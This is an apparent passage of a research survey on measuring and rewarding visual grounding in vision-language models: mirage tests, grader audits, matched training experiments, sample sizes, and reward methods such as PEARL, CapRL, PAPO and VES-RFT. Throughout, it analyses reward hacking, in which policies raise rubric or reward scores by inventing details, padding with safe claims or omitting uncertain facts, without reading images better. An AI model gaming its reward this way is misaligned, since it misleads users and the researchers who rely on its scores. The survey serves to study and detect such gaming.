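The published counts allow a closer look at MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects. Its designers had already tried to filter out questions that text-only models could solve.

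| Model | With images | Without images | Gain from images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 points | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 points | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 points | 73% |

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. These questions have four options, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. Without images, the models beat that rate by only 20 to 25 points. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, that margin is smaller than the gain from images. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, where random guessing scores 50% and images can add at most 50 points. The headline finding therefore shows that a large part of a benchmark score can come from something other than vision, but not that the models mostly ignore images.

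Training can increase the accuracy a model reaches without images. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. A model trained with reinforcement learning could learn similar regularities, so a gain of a few points on MMMU-Pro is not by itself evidence of better grounding. Researchers who claim better grounding should also report accuracy without images, before and after training. If accuracy rises from 60% to 64% with images and from 40% to 44% without them, the images contribute 20 points both times.

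The prompt for a no-image check should not mention that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Telling a model that the image is missing can therefore lead to an underestimate of how well it performs without the image.

Another proposal is to discard every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without images. This left 428 questions in MMMU-Pro and lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with images from 76.0% to 67.1%. The filter removes questions that models answered by lucky guesses as well as those they answered through real shortcuts, which can push scores too low. On the filtered version of a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, less than the 20% expected from guessing. Filtered benchmarks are useful for comparing the models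 used in the filtering, but not as absolute measures of vision.

Even a question that requires the image usually tests only the final answer. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that identified a flower species correctly but gave the wrong number of visible petals.

### Looking for the problem inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's internal activations whether it was answering as it would have without the image. Two open models, with 2 and 32 billion parameters, answered questions with and without the image. The researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if both runs reached the same conclusion in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the run without the image stated that something was missing. They then trained a probe (a small classifier)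 to predict the label from the activations recorded with the image. To keep the probe from relying on the topic, they used rephrasings of the same question about the same image that had received different labels as training data.

A linear probe on the models' main internal states was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier given only the response text was right 45% to 67% of the time and did worse than the probe in every comparison. The internal states therefore contain some information about the label that the text does not.

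The probe's accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when it received the difference between the model's activations with and without the image. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the label depends on what the model wrote without the image. The labels are also imperfect, since a model that reads Q2 correctly as 19 but would have guessed 19 without the image counts as mirage-like even though it used the chart.

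Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two mechanisms: answering from regularities in the text, and forming a false internal picture. They present this as a hypothesis, since their evidence is correlational. Probes might give developers of open models a warning during training that takes little compute, but they don't identify which claims are false.

### Level one: change one fact in the answer

A more direct test can examine the grader first, then the use of the image, and finally the effects of training.

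For the first level, researchers take an image whose facts people have verified and an answer that meets every criterion. They change one visual fact, such as Q2 from 19 to 17, and leave the length, tone and other claims alone. The grader judges both versions exactly as it would in training. The main measure is

false acceptance rate = changed facts that the grader still accepts / changed facts that a criterion covers

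Evaluators should also count how often the grader rejects criteria that the edit did not affect, because a grader that rejects everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero. In a separate set of edits, they should add false claims that no criterion covers, such as a claim that there is a target line at 18, and measure how often the score falls.

Existing tests only partly check whether a rubric score tracks visual accuracy. The audit of RLR³ counted false acceptances for each criterion but did not include correct answers that contained an invented detail. Park and colleagues changed single visual details, but their graders scored whole answers.

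Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, ran a similar test on nine graders. They inserted one visual error into a written solution and checked whether the grader scored the correct version higher. Llama-3.2-Vision did so 48% of the time, GPT-4o 65% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 87%, averaged over four datasets. A grader that could not see the image should succeed at most half the time, and less often if it gave many ties.

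The result of the test depends on which types of error it includes. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) found in *HalDec-Bench* that models were especially poor at noticing wrong directions and wrong counts. A grader could look reliable on color changes and still miss most counting errors, so the results should list each error type separately.

The main weakness of testing with inserted errors is that they are easier to find than natural ones. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models mark the false words in long image descriptions. Some descriptions contained real mistakes by Gemini 3 Pro, and others contained mistakes that a model had inserted into corrected text. The researchers had already removed inserted errors that a text-only model could spot. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked words that are false with the share of false words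 that the model marks.

| Model | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The models ranked similarly on both kinds of error, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Inserted errors may therefore be good enough for choosing between graders, but a low false acceptance rate on them is weak evidence of a low rate in training. Marking exact words is harder than judging a stated criterion, so the gap could be smaller for rubric graders. Adding mistakes that the policy actually makes would make the test a better estimate of the false acceptance rate in training.

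### Level two: change the image

The second level keeps the text fixed and changes the picture. *It's Not What the Image Shows*, a study of how irrelevant context affects graders, describes two expectations from behavioural testing. The grader's verdict should stay the same when a change doesn't affect the correct verdict, and move in a known direction when it does. If an answer gives Q2 as 17 and an edit lowers the bar from 19 to 17, the claim becomes true and the grader should accept it. Saving the original chart in another file format should not change the verdict.

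Khanbayov and Kurban measure this as

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after a meaningful edit − share that change after a harmless one

In the audit, the graders changed their verdicts after 41% of meaningful edits and 4% of harmless ones. They were therefore responding to more than small pixel changes, but they often kept the same verdict when the correct one had changed.

A grader can use the image and still get a low grounding score, since it may read the original correctly but fail to notice the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the correct solution every time with the original images, yet its grounding score was zero. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend always reporting the result on unedited images too. They also found that some underlying scores on those questions changed without crossing the cutoff for a favorable verdict. With a yes-or-no rubric,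 such changes would not affect the reward, so the low grounding score would still matter.

Removing the image is simpler but less informative, because a grader may react to a missing picture without checking what a picture shows. The four proprietary graders changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was the wrong image. Four open models changed 24% and 41%, respectively. The test therefore needs wrong and edited images as well as blank ones.

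When the grader sees only text, researchers can still test the policy by changing the image it receives. They can ask the same question with the original chart, an edited chart, an unrelated chart and a blank image. The policy should report the new value for the edited chart and state that it cannot answer from the unrelated chart or the blank image. If its rubric score is 0.8 with the original chart and 0.5 with a blank image, more than half of that score does not require the chart.

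An evaluator needs to know what the policy saw to judge these answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares a text-only judge with one that receives descriptions of the images. The judge with descriptions marked 190 answers as acknowledging a wrong image from the same subject area. The text-only judge classified 134 of those answers as describing an image that was not there.

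This level tests whether a grader's verdicts depend on the image, not whether they are correct. A grader that always gives the opposite of the correct verdict will still have a perfect grounding score. Good edits are also hard to make. Khanbayov and Kurban dropped one dataset because only 70% of its edits were valid after seven rounds of fixes.

Neither of their measures predicted which graders would choose well among several answers. On chart questions, the share of visually wrong choices ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision. VisualPRM-8B had the second-highest grounding score of the nine graders but chose a wrong answer 42% of the time. Nine graders are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results are a reason to run the training experiment.

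### Level three: train matched policies

The third level measures what the reward does to a policy.

1. Start every policy from the same model and use the same images, number of answers and training steps. Train one with a final-answer reward. Train four more with rubrics, combining a text-only or image-seeing grader with a rubric that has only presence criteria or one that also has absence criteria.
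2. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Save each policy at regular intervals and have it answer questions about images that it did not train on.
4. Divide the answers into separate visual claims. People who don't know which policy wrote an answer then check each claim against the image.
5. Plot the rubric score and claim precision over the course of training.

If the rubric score rises while claim precision falls, the reward has stopped tracking visual accuracy. Measuring both over time helps distinguish this from ordinary grading bias. As Yang and colleagues point out in their text experiments, a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve but not bend it downward while the training score rises.

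Comparing the four rubric policies helps locate the cause of a drop in precision. If precision falls only under the text-only grader, the likely cause is the grader's lack of access to the image. If it falls under both graders but only with presence criteria, the rubric is the more likely cause. The exploitation rate from the text experiments can also show how much newly earned credit other judges reject.

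A total rubric score can hide a decline in perception. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the score fell systematically during text training as the total rose. A visual study should therefore report scores for perception separately from those for reasoning and format.

This level of testing takes a lot of resources, and its results apply only to the policies, images and graders tested. It can also miss reward hacking that would begin after the last saved training step.

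### How many claims to check

Small differences in claim precision require large samples. To compare two policies with precisions p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent claims per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For precisions of 90% and 87%,

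n = 7.85 · (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

A difference between 90% and 80% would need only about 200 claims per policy.

Claims from the same answer are not independent. A policy that misreads a chart's scale will get several bars wrong at once, so ten claims about one chart contain less information than ten claims about different charts. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using only one test image with each set of examples, because repeated tests on a shared set would have overstated their statistical power.

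The usual correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises to about 3,360 claims from 336 answers. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 6,550 claims from 655 answers. Testing both policies on the same images can reduce these numbers, because it removes some of the variation between easy and hard pictures.

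For DetailVerifyBench, a professional company charged 17 yuan to check and correct a description with errors and 12 yuan to check one without. The descriptions averaged about 200 words. At those prices, checking 336 answers from each of two policies at five points in training would cost roughly 40,000 to 57,000 yuan. Checking more claims makes the estimate for one trained policy more precise, but finding out whether a second training run would produce the same result requires repeating the training.

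### Who should check them, and by what rule

The evaluator must differ from the training grader, which would probably accept the same mistakes it rewarded during training. In the text experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training grader's family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected before training. After training, this share rose to nearly half.

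Models also have trouble finding their own visual mistakes. Saito and colleagues measured how well models separated correct from incorrect sentences in image descriptions, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 58.2 on its own descriptions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.7 on them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2 on its own descriptions, but no other model exceeded 62.2 on those, so its errors were hard for every model tested to detect.

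A second model may miss the same errors as the grader, even if it comes from another company. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges provided about as much independent information as two. People therefore need to check at least a random sample of claims, including some that the models accept. Models can do more of the checking when the claims are simple. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which concerns whether objects are present in an image, human and automatic grading agreed on 95.5% of 200 responses.

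The evaluation also needs a rule for claims that the image neither supports nor contradicts, and existing studies differ on how to treat them. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) generally treats them as hallucinations, for example "This is a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach. Saito and colleagues label unclear cases as unknown and exclude them.

Suppose the image supports 88 of 100 claims, contradicts 7 and leaves 5 undecided. Claim precision is 88% if undecided claims count as wrong and about 93% if evaluators exclude them. The choice of rule changes the result by about five points, so evaluators should record all three categories and report precision under both rules.

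### What would count for or against rubrics

Claim precision can improve because a policy reads images better or because it says less. The following figures are hypothetical averages per answer.

| Policy | Visual claims | Correct | False | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Writes more at the same accuracy | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Makes only safe claims | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 97.5% |
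| Reads images better | 12 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 95% |

Only the last policy is clearly better. The one that writes more gives users twice as many errors at the same precision, and the cautious one omits more than half of the correct information. A study should therefore report answer length, the number of claims and the number of false claims. It should also report how many important facts the answers include, because otherwise an increase in trivial but correct claims would look like progress.

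The test would favor rubrics if training with them led to higher claim precision than training with the final-answer reward, with at least as many important facts and no more false claims per answer. The result should hold across training runs and when judged by people who did not see the rubric. If only the policy trained with the image-seeing grader achieved this result, it would support rubric rewards from graders that see the image, but not from text-only graders.

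A rising rubric score would be evidence against the rubric reward if precision fell, or if false claims increased without a compensating gain in important facts. If precision stayed level as the score rose, the policy might have learned to include more of the requested facts without reading images more accurately. A study that finds no decline in precision also needs to have checked enough claims, since a study with 200 claims per policy could easily miss a three-point decline.

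### Datasets with checked visual facts

Several datasets can supply material for the first two levels.

| Source | Contents | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 images, including 200 charts, with long descriptions that people corrected | Testing graders on real and inserted errors |
| Saito and colleagues | About 104,000 sentences from image descriptions, of which people marked 16,800 as incorrect | Comparing graders on errors from different models |
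| *PVFH-Bench* | Labels for whether objects are present, with a human audit | Testing claims about objects |

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) provides 1,259 short statements about images. Of these, 689 are true, 351 are obviously false and 219 are false in ways that are hard to notice. The last group is the most relevant to plausible claims. The human-checked descriptions and criteria in PerceptionRubrics are also suitable for testing rubric graders directly.

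*HalluWord* (2026) labels individual false words in answers to visual questions. Two models propose the labels and people review them. Under its instructions, an answer can match the known solution and still contain false details, so the labels are useful for testing claims that a rubric doesn't list.

Level three still requires new human checks even with these datasets, because their labels apply to sentences that other models wrote, and a newly trained policy will produce claims that no one has checked. A corrected description can speed up checking, but checkers can't use it to settle claims about details it leaves out.

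### The closest experiments so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the whole third level on images, with rubric rewards, matched graders and human-checked claims over the course of training. Jia and colleagues did track one measure of faithfulness while training AutoRubric, the share of solutions whose reasoning conflicted with the answer. This share grew with the final-answer reward and stayed lower with AutoRubric. The measure does not compare the reasoning with the image.

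Yao and colleagues tracked a separate model's ratings alongside the training reward. The ratings fell steadily with the simplest reward and the smallest policy. However, the study computed rewards with formulas instead of rubrics and did not measure claim precision.

The closest experiment on visual claims is *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write long image descriptions. The runs used the same 10,000 images and differed mainly in their rewards. At several points in training, the researchers counted false claims and missing facts on 160 other images with human-labelled descriptions. When the reward was a judge's single overall score for each description, false claims fell quickly, but the descriptions became much shorter and omitted more facts. The cautious policy in the table above shows the same pattern. Counting only false claims would have made this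 reward look successful.

Gemini 3 Pro both provided the training rewards and counted the errors in the evaluation. It used human descriptions as a reference, but people did not check the policies' claims. It counted an additional claim as false only if the image contradicted it, so claims that could not be verified from the image were not penalized. The rewards also did not come from question-specific rubrics. Having people check a sample of descriptions from the saved policies would show whether the fall in false claims was real or whether the policies had partly learned to make errors that Gemini does not detect.

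## Rewards that check the image in other ways

A rubric reward depends on a list of criteria that someone writes before training. Researchers have also tied rewards to the image by checking every claim in an answer, asking separate perception questions, testing how useful a description is to a model that can't see the image, comparing the policy's behaviour with and without the image, and checking for matches with human annotations. Most of these rewards still let a policy score well while making some false visual claims.

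### Every claim in the answer

Checking claims one by one is older than rubric training. FaithScore, a 2023 measure of hallucination, splits a description into single facts and checks each against the image. RLAIF-V, from 2024, used a similar split for training. A vision-language model judged each claim in several candidate answers, and the policy learned to prefer answers with fewer rejected claims.

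Newer methods calculate a reward from a description's claims during reinforcement learning. *BalCapRL* (2026) splits both the policy's description and a reference description into claims that each make one point. Its reward uses claim precision and recall, where recall is the share of the reference claims that the policy's description covers.

*CCCaption* (2026) rewards similar qualities, which it calls correctness and completeness. Precision can be measured without a list of expected facts, so it can penalise invented details that nobody anticipated. Recall does need such a list, which will be imperfect because, as *VCap* (2026) points out, nobody can in practice write down every fact in an image, and a reference description may contain mistakes.

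A rubric could replace the reference description, because a rubric's score already measures coverage. The table shows three answers about the bar chart used earlier. The first makes the four claims in the rubric, the second makes the same claims but adds an invented legend, target line and footnote, and the third leaves out Q1.

| Answer | Rubric score | Advantage | Precision | Advantage | Average of both | Advantage |
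|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four listed claims | 1.0 | +0.71 | 1.0 | +0.71 | 1.0 | +1.20 |
| The four listed claims and three inventions | 1.0 | +0.71 | 0.57 | −1.41 | 0.79 | −1.25 |
| Three listed claims, Q1 left out | 0.8 | −1.41 | 1.0 | +0.71 | 0.9 | +0.05 |

Training on the rubric score alone reinforces the invented details, and training on precision alone reinforces the incomplete answer as strongly as the complete one. When the reward is the average of the two scores, only the complete and accurate answer becomes clearly more likely.

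A policy can still raise its precision without removing an error. An answer with three true claims and one false claim has a precision of 75%. If the policy adds 16 safe observations, such as that the chart has four bars, precision rises to 95% and the false claim remains. A fixed penalty for each false claim would prevent this, but it would also encourage the policy to write less. Grading instructions can have the same effect. In one version of the instructions in *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge is told to penalise hallucination more than omission, which gives a policy a reason to leave out anything uncertain.

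The check also depends on finding all the claims. *OmniHallu* (2026), a system for detecting hallucinations, uses GPT-4.1 to split texts into claims. The split had an average coverage of 0.92 and a redundancy of 1.15 when compared with claims that people wrote for 300 samples. A false claim among the missing 8% would go unpenalised, and a repeated claim would count twice. OmniHallu then has three vision-language models judge each claim about an attribute or relation, so a group of eight answers with 20 such claims each would need 480 verdicts. The judges can also misread the image, even with the kind of training that MJ1 and Perception-Judge received.

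Giving one verdict on the whole answer takes less compute. In their chart experiments, Yao and colleagues had a model label each answer as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded, based on the answer's key claims. They told the model to reject refusals that only name objects in the picture. But the model may not count an invented target line as a key claim, so an answer with one could still be labeled grounded.

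Checking claims separately also lets training penalise only the false words, which basic GRPO cannot do. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a second model to evaluate the perception steps in an answer, then uses that model's output in GRPO to penalise the hallucinated words.

In *Grounding the Score* (2026), the policy states the visual fact behind each reasoning step, such as "the radius is 2". Another model extracts facts from the image, and if the stated facts match these poorly overall, the steps that depend on the image lose credit. The method uses the scores to choose among finished answers, not to train the policy. If the scores were used as a training reward, the policy could avoid the check by stating no visual facts, because steps without one keep their full credit.

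### Perception questions with known answers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, test perception separately from reasoning. Their method, PEARL, has four steps.

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes simple questions about the visual evidence that each problem requires, with short answers that a program can check. For the bar chart, these might ask for the values of Q1, Q2 and Q4.
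2. During training, the policy answers all the perception questions in one prompt, without reasoning. It does this five times, and p is the average share of correct answers.
3. If p is 0, the policy skips the original problem. Otherwise it writes five full solutions, which receive a final-answer reward.
4. The method multiplies the advantage of every solution by p or 0.5, whichever is smaller. The policy also learns directly from its perception answers, and this part of the objective has a weight of 0.1.

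PEARL does not check the claims in the solutions. The policy answers the perception questions in a separate prompt, and nothing compares those answers with its reasoning. It could answer 19 to Q2 and then use 14 in a solution. All five solutions to a problem also share the same multiplier, so the gate changes how strongly the policy learns from the problem but not which solutions it reinforces. A solution with a false reading and the right conclusion still has a higher advantage than one with the wrong conclusion.

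The gate is also lenient. If the policy always reads Q1 and Q4 correctly but always misreads Q2, p is 2/3, and the solutions still get the maximum multiplier of 0.5. The policy attempts the problem if even one of fifteen answers is correct, although it then learns little from the attempt.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of PEARL one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter policy and measured its average score on six reasoning benchmarks.

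| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1% |
| Final-answer reward with GRPO | 44.2% |
| With perception questions | 45.8% |
| With a new rule for selecting training problems and no penalty for drifting from the reference copy | 46.7% |
| Full PEARL, with the gate | 47.9% |

The perception questions add 1.6 points and the gate adds 1.2. In a separate test, the researchers set the weight of the perception answers to 0, which, according to the formula, keeps the gate but removes direct training on the questions. The average was only 44.8%, so the gate may add little on its own. The gain also depends on tuning, since weights of 0.5 and 1 gave 46.2% and 45.2%.

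There is some direct evidence that PEARL improves perception. On one of the benchmarks, final-answer training reduced reasoning errors but left perception errors almost unchanged, while PEARL reduced both. Training on the perception questions without the original problems raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 40.1% to about 42.5% on each of two other datasets. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, final-answer training lowered the average from 62.0% to 61.1%, and PEARL raised it to 63.5%.

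In one experiment, a model wrote a larger set of questions from a detailed description of each image to cover more of its content, but the average fell from 47.9% to 45.5%. Adding questions is therefore not an easy way to deal with unlisted claims. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also trains models on a separate perception task with checkable answers. Such tasks can improve how a policy reads images in general, but they don't penalise specific false claims in its later answers.

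### Descriptions that another model can use

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, reward image descriptions for being useful. The policy describes an image, and a text-only model with 3 billion parameters uses the description to answer multiple-choice questions about it. The reward is

R = correct answers / N

where N is the number of times the model answers a question. The order of the options changes each time, because the model tends to favour certain positions.

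Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions. Xing and colleagues kept only those that a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, which left about 75,000 images. This filter removes many questions that a model could answer from the wording alone. It also removes questions about details the small model could not read, which may be the details a policy most needs training on.

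The main evaluation has a text-only model answer questions from 11 benchmarks using the policy's descriptions.

| Source of the descriptions | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, untrained | 39.9% |
| Same model, trained with a grader that favoured short descriptions | 38.4% |
| Same model, trained with a grader that favoured long descriptions | 42.5% |
| Same model, trained with CapRL | 48.3% |
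| 72-billion-parameter model, no CapRL training | 48.3% |

The two graders gave each description an overall score. With the first, the policy eventually wrote only ":description", and with the second, it wrote long passages that had little to do with the image. CapRL avoided both failures, but this evaluation uses almost the same procedure as its training reward, so a high score is not independent evidence of accuracy.

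*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and reports separate measures of accuracy and completeness. The image results are for a 3-billion-parameter policy and the video results for a 4-billion-parameter one.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Images: coverage | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| Images: factuality | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Videos, Dream-1K: recall | 33.4 | 45.4 |
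| Videos, Dream-1K: precision | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| Videos, CaReBench objects: recall | 29.9 | 54.8 |
| Videos, CaReBench objects: precision | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The image policy covered much more but was barely more accurate, and the video policy became less precise. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in precision partly to occasional hallucinations in longer descriptions and partly to true details that the reference descriptions leave out. The second explanation is weaker for Dream-1K, because they had already obtained fuller references for it and relaxed the matching to accept plausible details missing from the originals. Relaxed matching can accept false details too, so the true precision on that benchmark may be lower than 82.3%.

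The reward could lower precision. Suppose a question has four options and the text-only model guesses whenever the description doesn't help, so it is right 25% of the time. If the policy adds a detail that has a 40% chance of being correct, the text-only model's chance of answering correctly rises to 40%. Adding the detail therefore raises the expected reward, even though the detail is more likely to be false than true. If no question covers the detail, adding it doesn't lower the reward.

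The policy does not receive the text-only model's questions in advance, so the reward favors careful descriptions of the whole image. One question per image gave most of the benefit. In a smaller experiment, the average on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 48.0% with one question per image and to 48.5% with three. CapRL++ also reduces the reward once a description exceeds 2,048 tokens. Without this penalty, more than 30% of the responses in training grew to the maximum length. The penalty discourages padding, but it does not distinguish true details from false ones.

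*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to questions with known answers. The policy first sees the image and writes a visual description, its reasoning and an answer. It then answers again using only the question and its own description. The visual reward is 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Vision-SR1 calculates separate advantages for the two rounds. In a timing test with a 7-billion-parameter model, training took 13 hours instead of 10.5.

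The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7% over seven benchmarks when trained with a final-answer reward and 52.2% with the visual reward. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations with yes-or-no questions, rose from 66.6% to 68.9%.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the policy answered correctly but wrote a description that was not enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash to reach the same answer. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the published average fell from 10.1% to 9.8% with the visual reward, but the plain average of the seven listed benchmark results is 8.7% both with and without it. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the plain average fell from 9.1% to 8.4% with the reward. These results give little reason to think the reward greatly improved the descriptions behind correct answers.

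Vision-SR1 can also reward a description that is false but leads to the right answer. A description that gives the bars as 10, 20, 16 and 22 gets full visual reward even though every value is wrong, because it still leads to the conclusion that Q2 rose most. A description that says only "Q2 rose most" gets full reward too, because the policy can repeat the statement when it answers again.

### Dependence on the image

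Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, keep the final-answer reward and add a term for relying on the image. Tests that remove the image can measure this reliance, while their method, PAPO, trains for it. It compares the probability of each answer given the original image with its probability given a copy in which black patches hide a large part of the picture, for example 60%:

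r = P(answer | question, image) / P(answer | question, masked image)

The training objective is then

GRPO objective + γ · (r − log r − 1) − entropy penalties

where γ sets the weight of the new term. The expression in brackets is 0 when hiding part of the image makes no difference, and it grows as the two probabilities move apart. The entropy penalties discourage the policy from spreading its probability over too many possible words.

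This term doesn't distinguish true readings from false ones. Suppose a policy reads every bar one unit too high. It might give "Q2 is 20" a probability of 0.8 with the chart and 0.1 with the masked copy, so r is 8 and the expression is about 4.9. If another policy gives the correct reading, "Q2 is 19", the same two probabilities, the expression has the same value. The final-answer reward can't separate these policies either, since both answer that Q2 rose most.

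PAPO raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter policy and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. About 60% of the larger policy's gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper's largest headline improvement, a relative gain of 17.5%, comes from a comparison with another training algorithm whose run collapsed.

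Manual review of individual errors provides better evidence of improved perception. Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a policy with final-answer training and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. They report that PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%. The review covered only wrong answers, so it missed any false visual claims in correct answers.

The new term can also make a policy collapse if its weight, γ, is too high. The 3-billion-parameter policy reached its best average, 49.9%, with γ at 0.02, but fell to 34.4% at 0.04. The 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed at 0.02 and began to write words unrelated to the problem. The term has no upper limit and rewards any difference between the two probabilities, even if the words make no sense.

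Before a collapse, the policy's choice of words became more random with both versions of the image. The entropy penalties target this randomness. With them, the 7-billion-parameter policy remained stable at 0.02 but still collapsed at 0.04. Hiding the entire image made collapse more likely and gave smaller gains than hiding 60% of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a completely black copy teaches the policy to attend to the image regardless of what it shows.

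Another reward depends on when the policy reports an observation. *Learning When to Look* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for making observations right after sentences with words such as "wait" or "verify", and penalizes it for doing this too often. The aim is to teach the policy to return to the image when it is uncertain. This part of the reward does not check whether the observation is correct, so "Q2 is 14" and "Q2 is 19" earn the same reward after "let me verify".

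### Matching human annotations

Human annotations give a more independent standard, because people's labels are less likely to share a model's misreadings. For photographs, a common measure is CHAIR:

CHAIR = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) considers 1 − CHAIR as a reward and points out that a policy can raise it by naming fewer objects. Suppose a photograph shows a person, a dog, a ball and a bench. A description that mentions only the dog scores 1, while one that mentions all four objects and a bicycle that isn't there scores 0.8. The paper therefore adds recall to the reward. Recall is 25% for the first description and 100% for the second.

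Hou, Li and colleagues, in *VES-RFT*, combine annotations with a reward for relying on the image. In simplified form, the total is

R = annotation score + λ · (uncertainty without the image − uncertainty with the image)

Uncertainty here is the entropy of a specific decision, such as whether the image contains a dog. According to the *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT*, λ is 1 in the main experiments. The annotation score for descriptions is 1 minus two hallucination rates and covers 80 kinds of object.

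The uncertainty term alone would reward confident mistakes. If a policy goes from 50% to 99% certain that there is a dog, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, whether or not the dog exists. The reward therefore needs the annotations to check whether the policy is right.

On POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if particular objects are present, the method raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 82.0% to 87.0% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 84.8% to 88.9%. The Qwen results need caution because the supplement also gives an F1 score of 70.9% for the model before this training. At 84.8% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test, F1 cannot be lower than about 82%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different set of answers.

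Hou and colleagues use the same checking rules in training and evaluation. This makes reward hacking harder to detect, because a policy that exploits the rules will also score well in the evaluation. The paper nevertheless describes the shared rules as a protection against hacking. The rules also check only which objects are present, so a description that puts a dog on the wrong side of a bench loses no reward, and the object labels do not help check descriptions of bar charts.

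Some methods reward the policy for marking the right region of an image. The usual measure for boxes is

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

RLR³'s fixed checks can also compare boxes and points with stored positions. A well-placed box shows that the policy found the right bar, but not that it read the bar correctly. The policy could draw a perfect box around the Q2 bar and still misreport its value as 14.

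### Choosing and combining rewards

Zhang and colleagues compare several of these methods on their six benchmarks. Among 7-billion-parameter policies, PEARL averaged 47.9%, PAPO with GRPO 45.8%, GRPO with a final-answer reward 44.2% and Vision-SR1 42.1%. This ranking does not show which method produces the fewest false claims, because all the scores depend on final answers and the policies may not have trained on the same data.

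| Reward | Annotations | Image-seeing grader | Extra computation | Catches unlisted false claims | Works for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim checking | None for precision, a reference or rubric for coverage | Yes | Splitting each answer and checking every claim | Yes, if it finds the claim and the grader reads the image correctly | Yes |
| PEARL | Perception questions with answers, which a model can write | No | A second set of short answers per problem | No | Only alongside another reward |
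| CapRL | Multiple-choice questions, which a model can write | No | A small text-only model answering questions | Only if a question depends on the claim | Yes, for descriptions |
| Vision-SR1 | A known final answer | No | A second answer from each description | No | No |
| PAPO | None for the added term | No | Another calculation with a masked image | No | Only alongside another reward |
| Object annotations, as in VES-RFT | Lists of objects in each image | No | Matching words, plus a calculation without the image for VES-RFT | Only false objects of the annotated kinds | Yes, but only for objects |

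Claim-by-claim checking is the most useful addition to a rubric because it measures precision, which a list of expected facts does not. Adding its score to the other reward terms is safer than using it as a gate, because a gate would cancel the reward for a long, accurate answer if the checker wrongly rejected a single claim.

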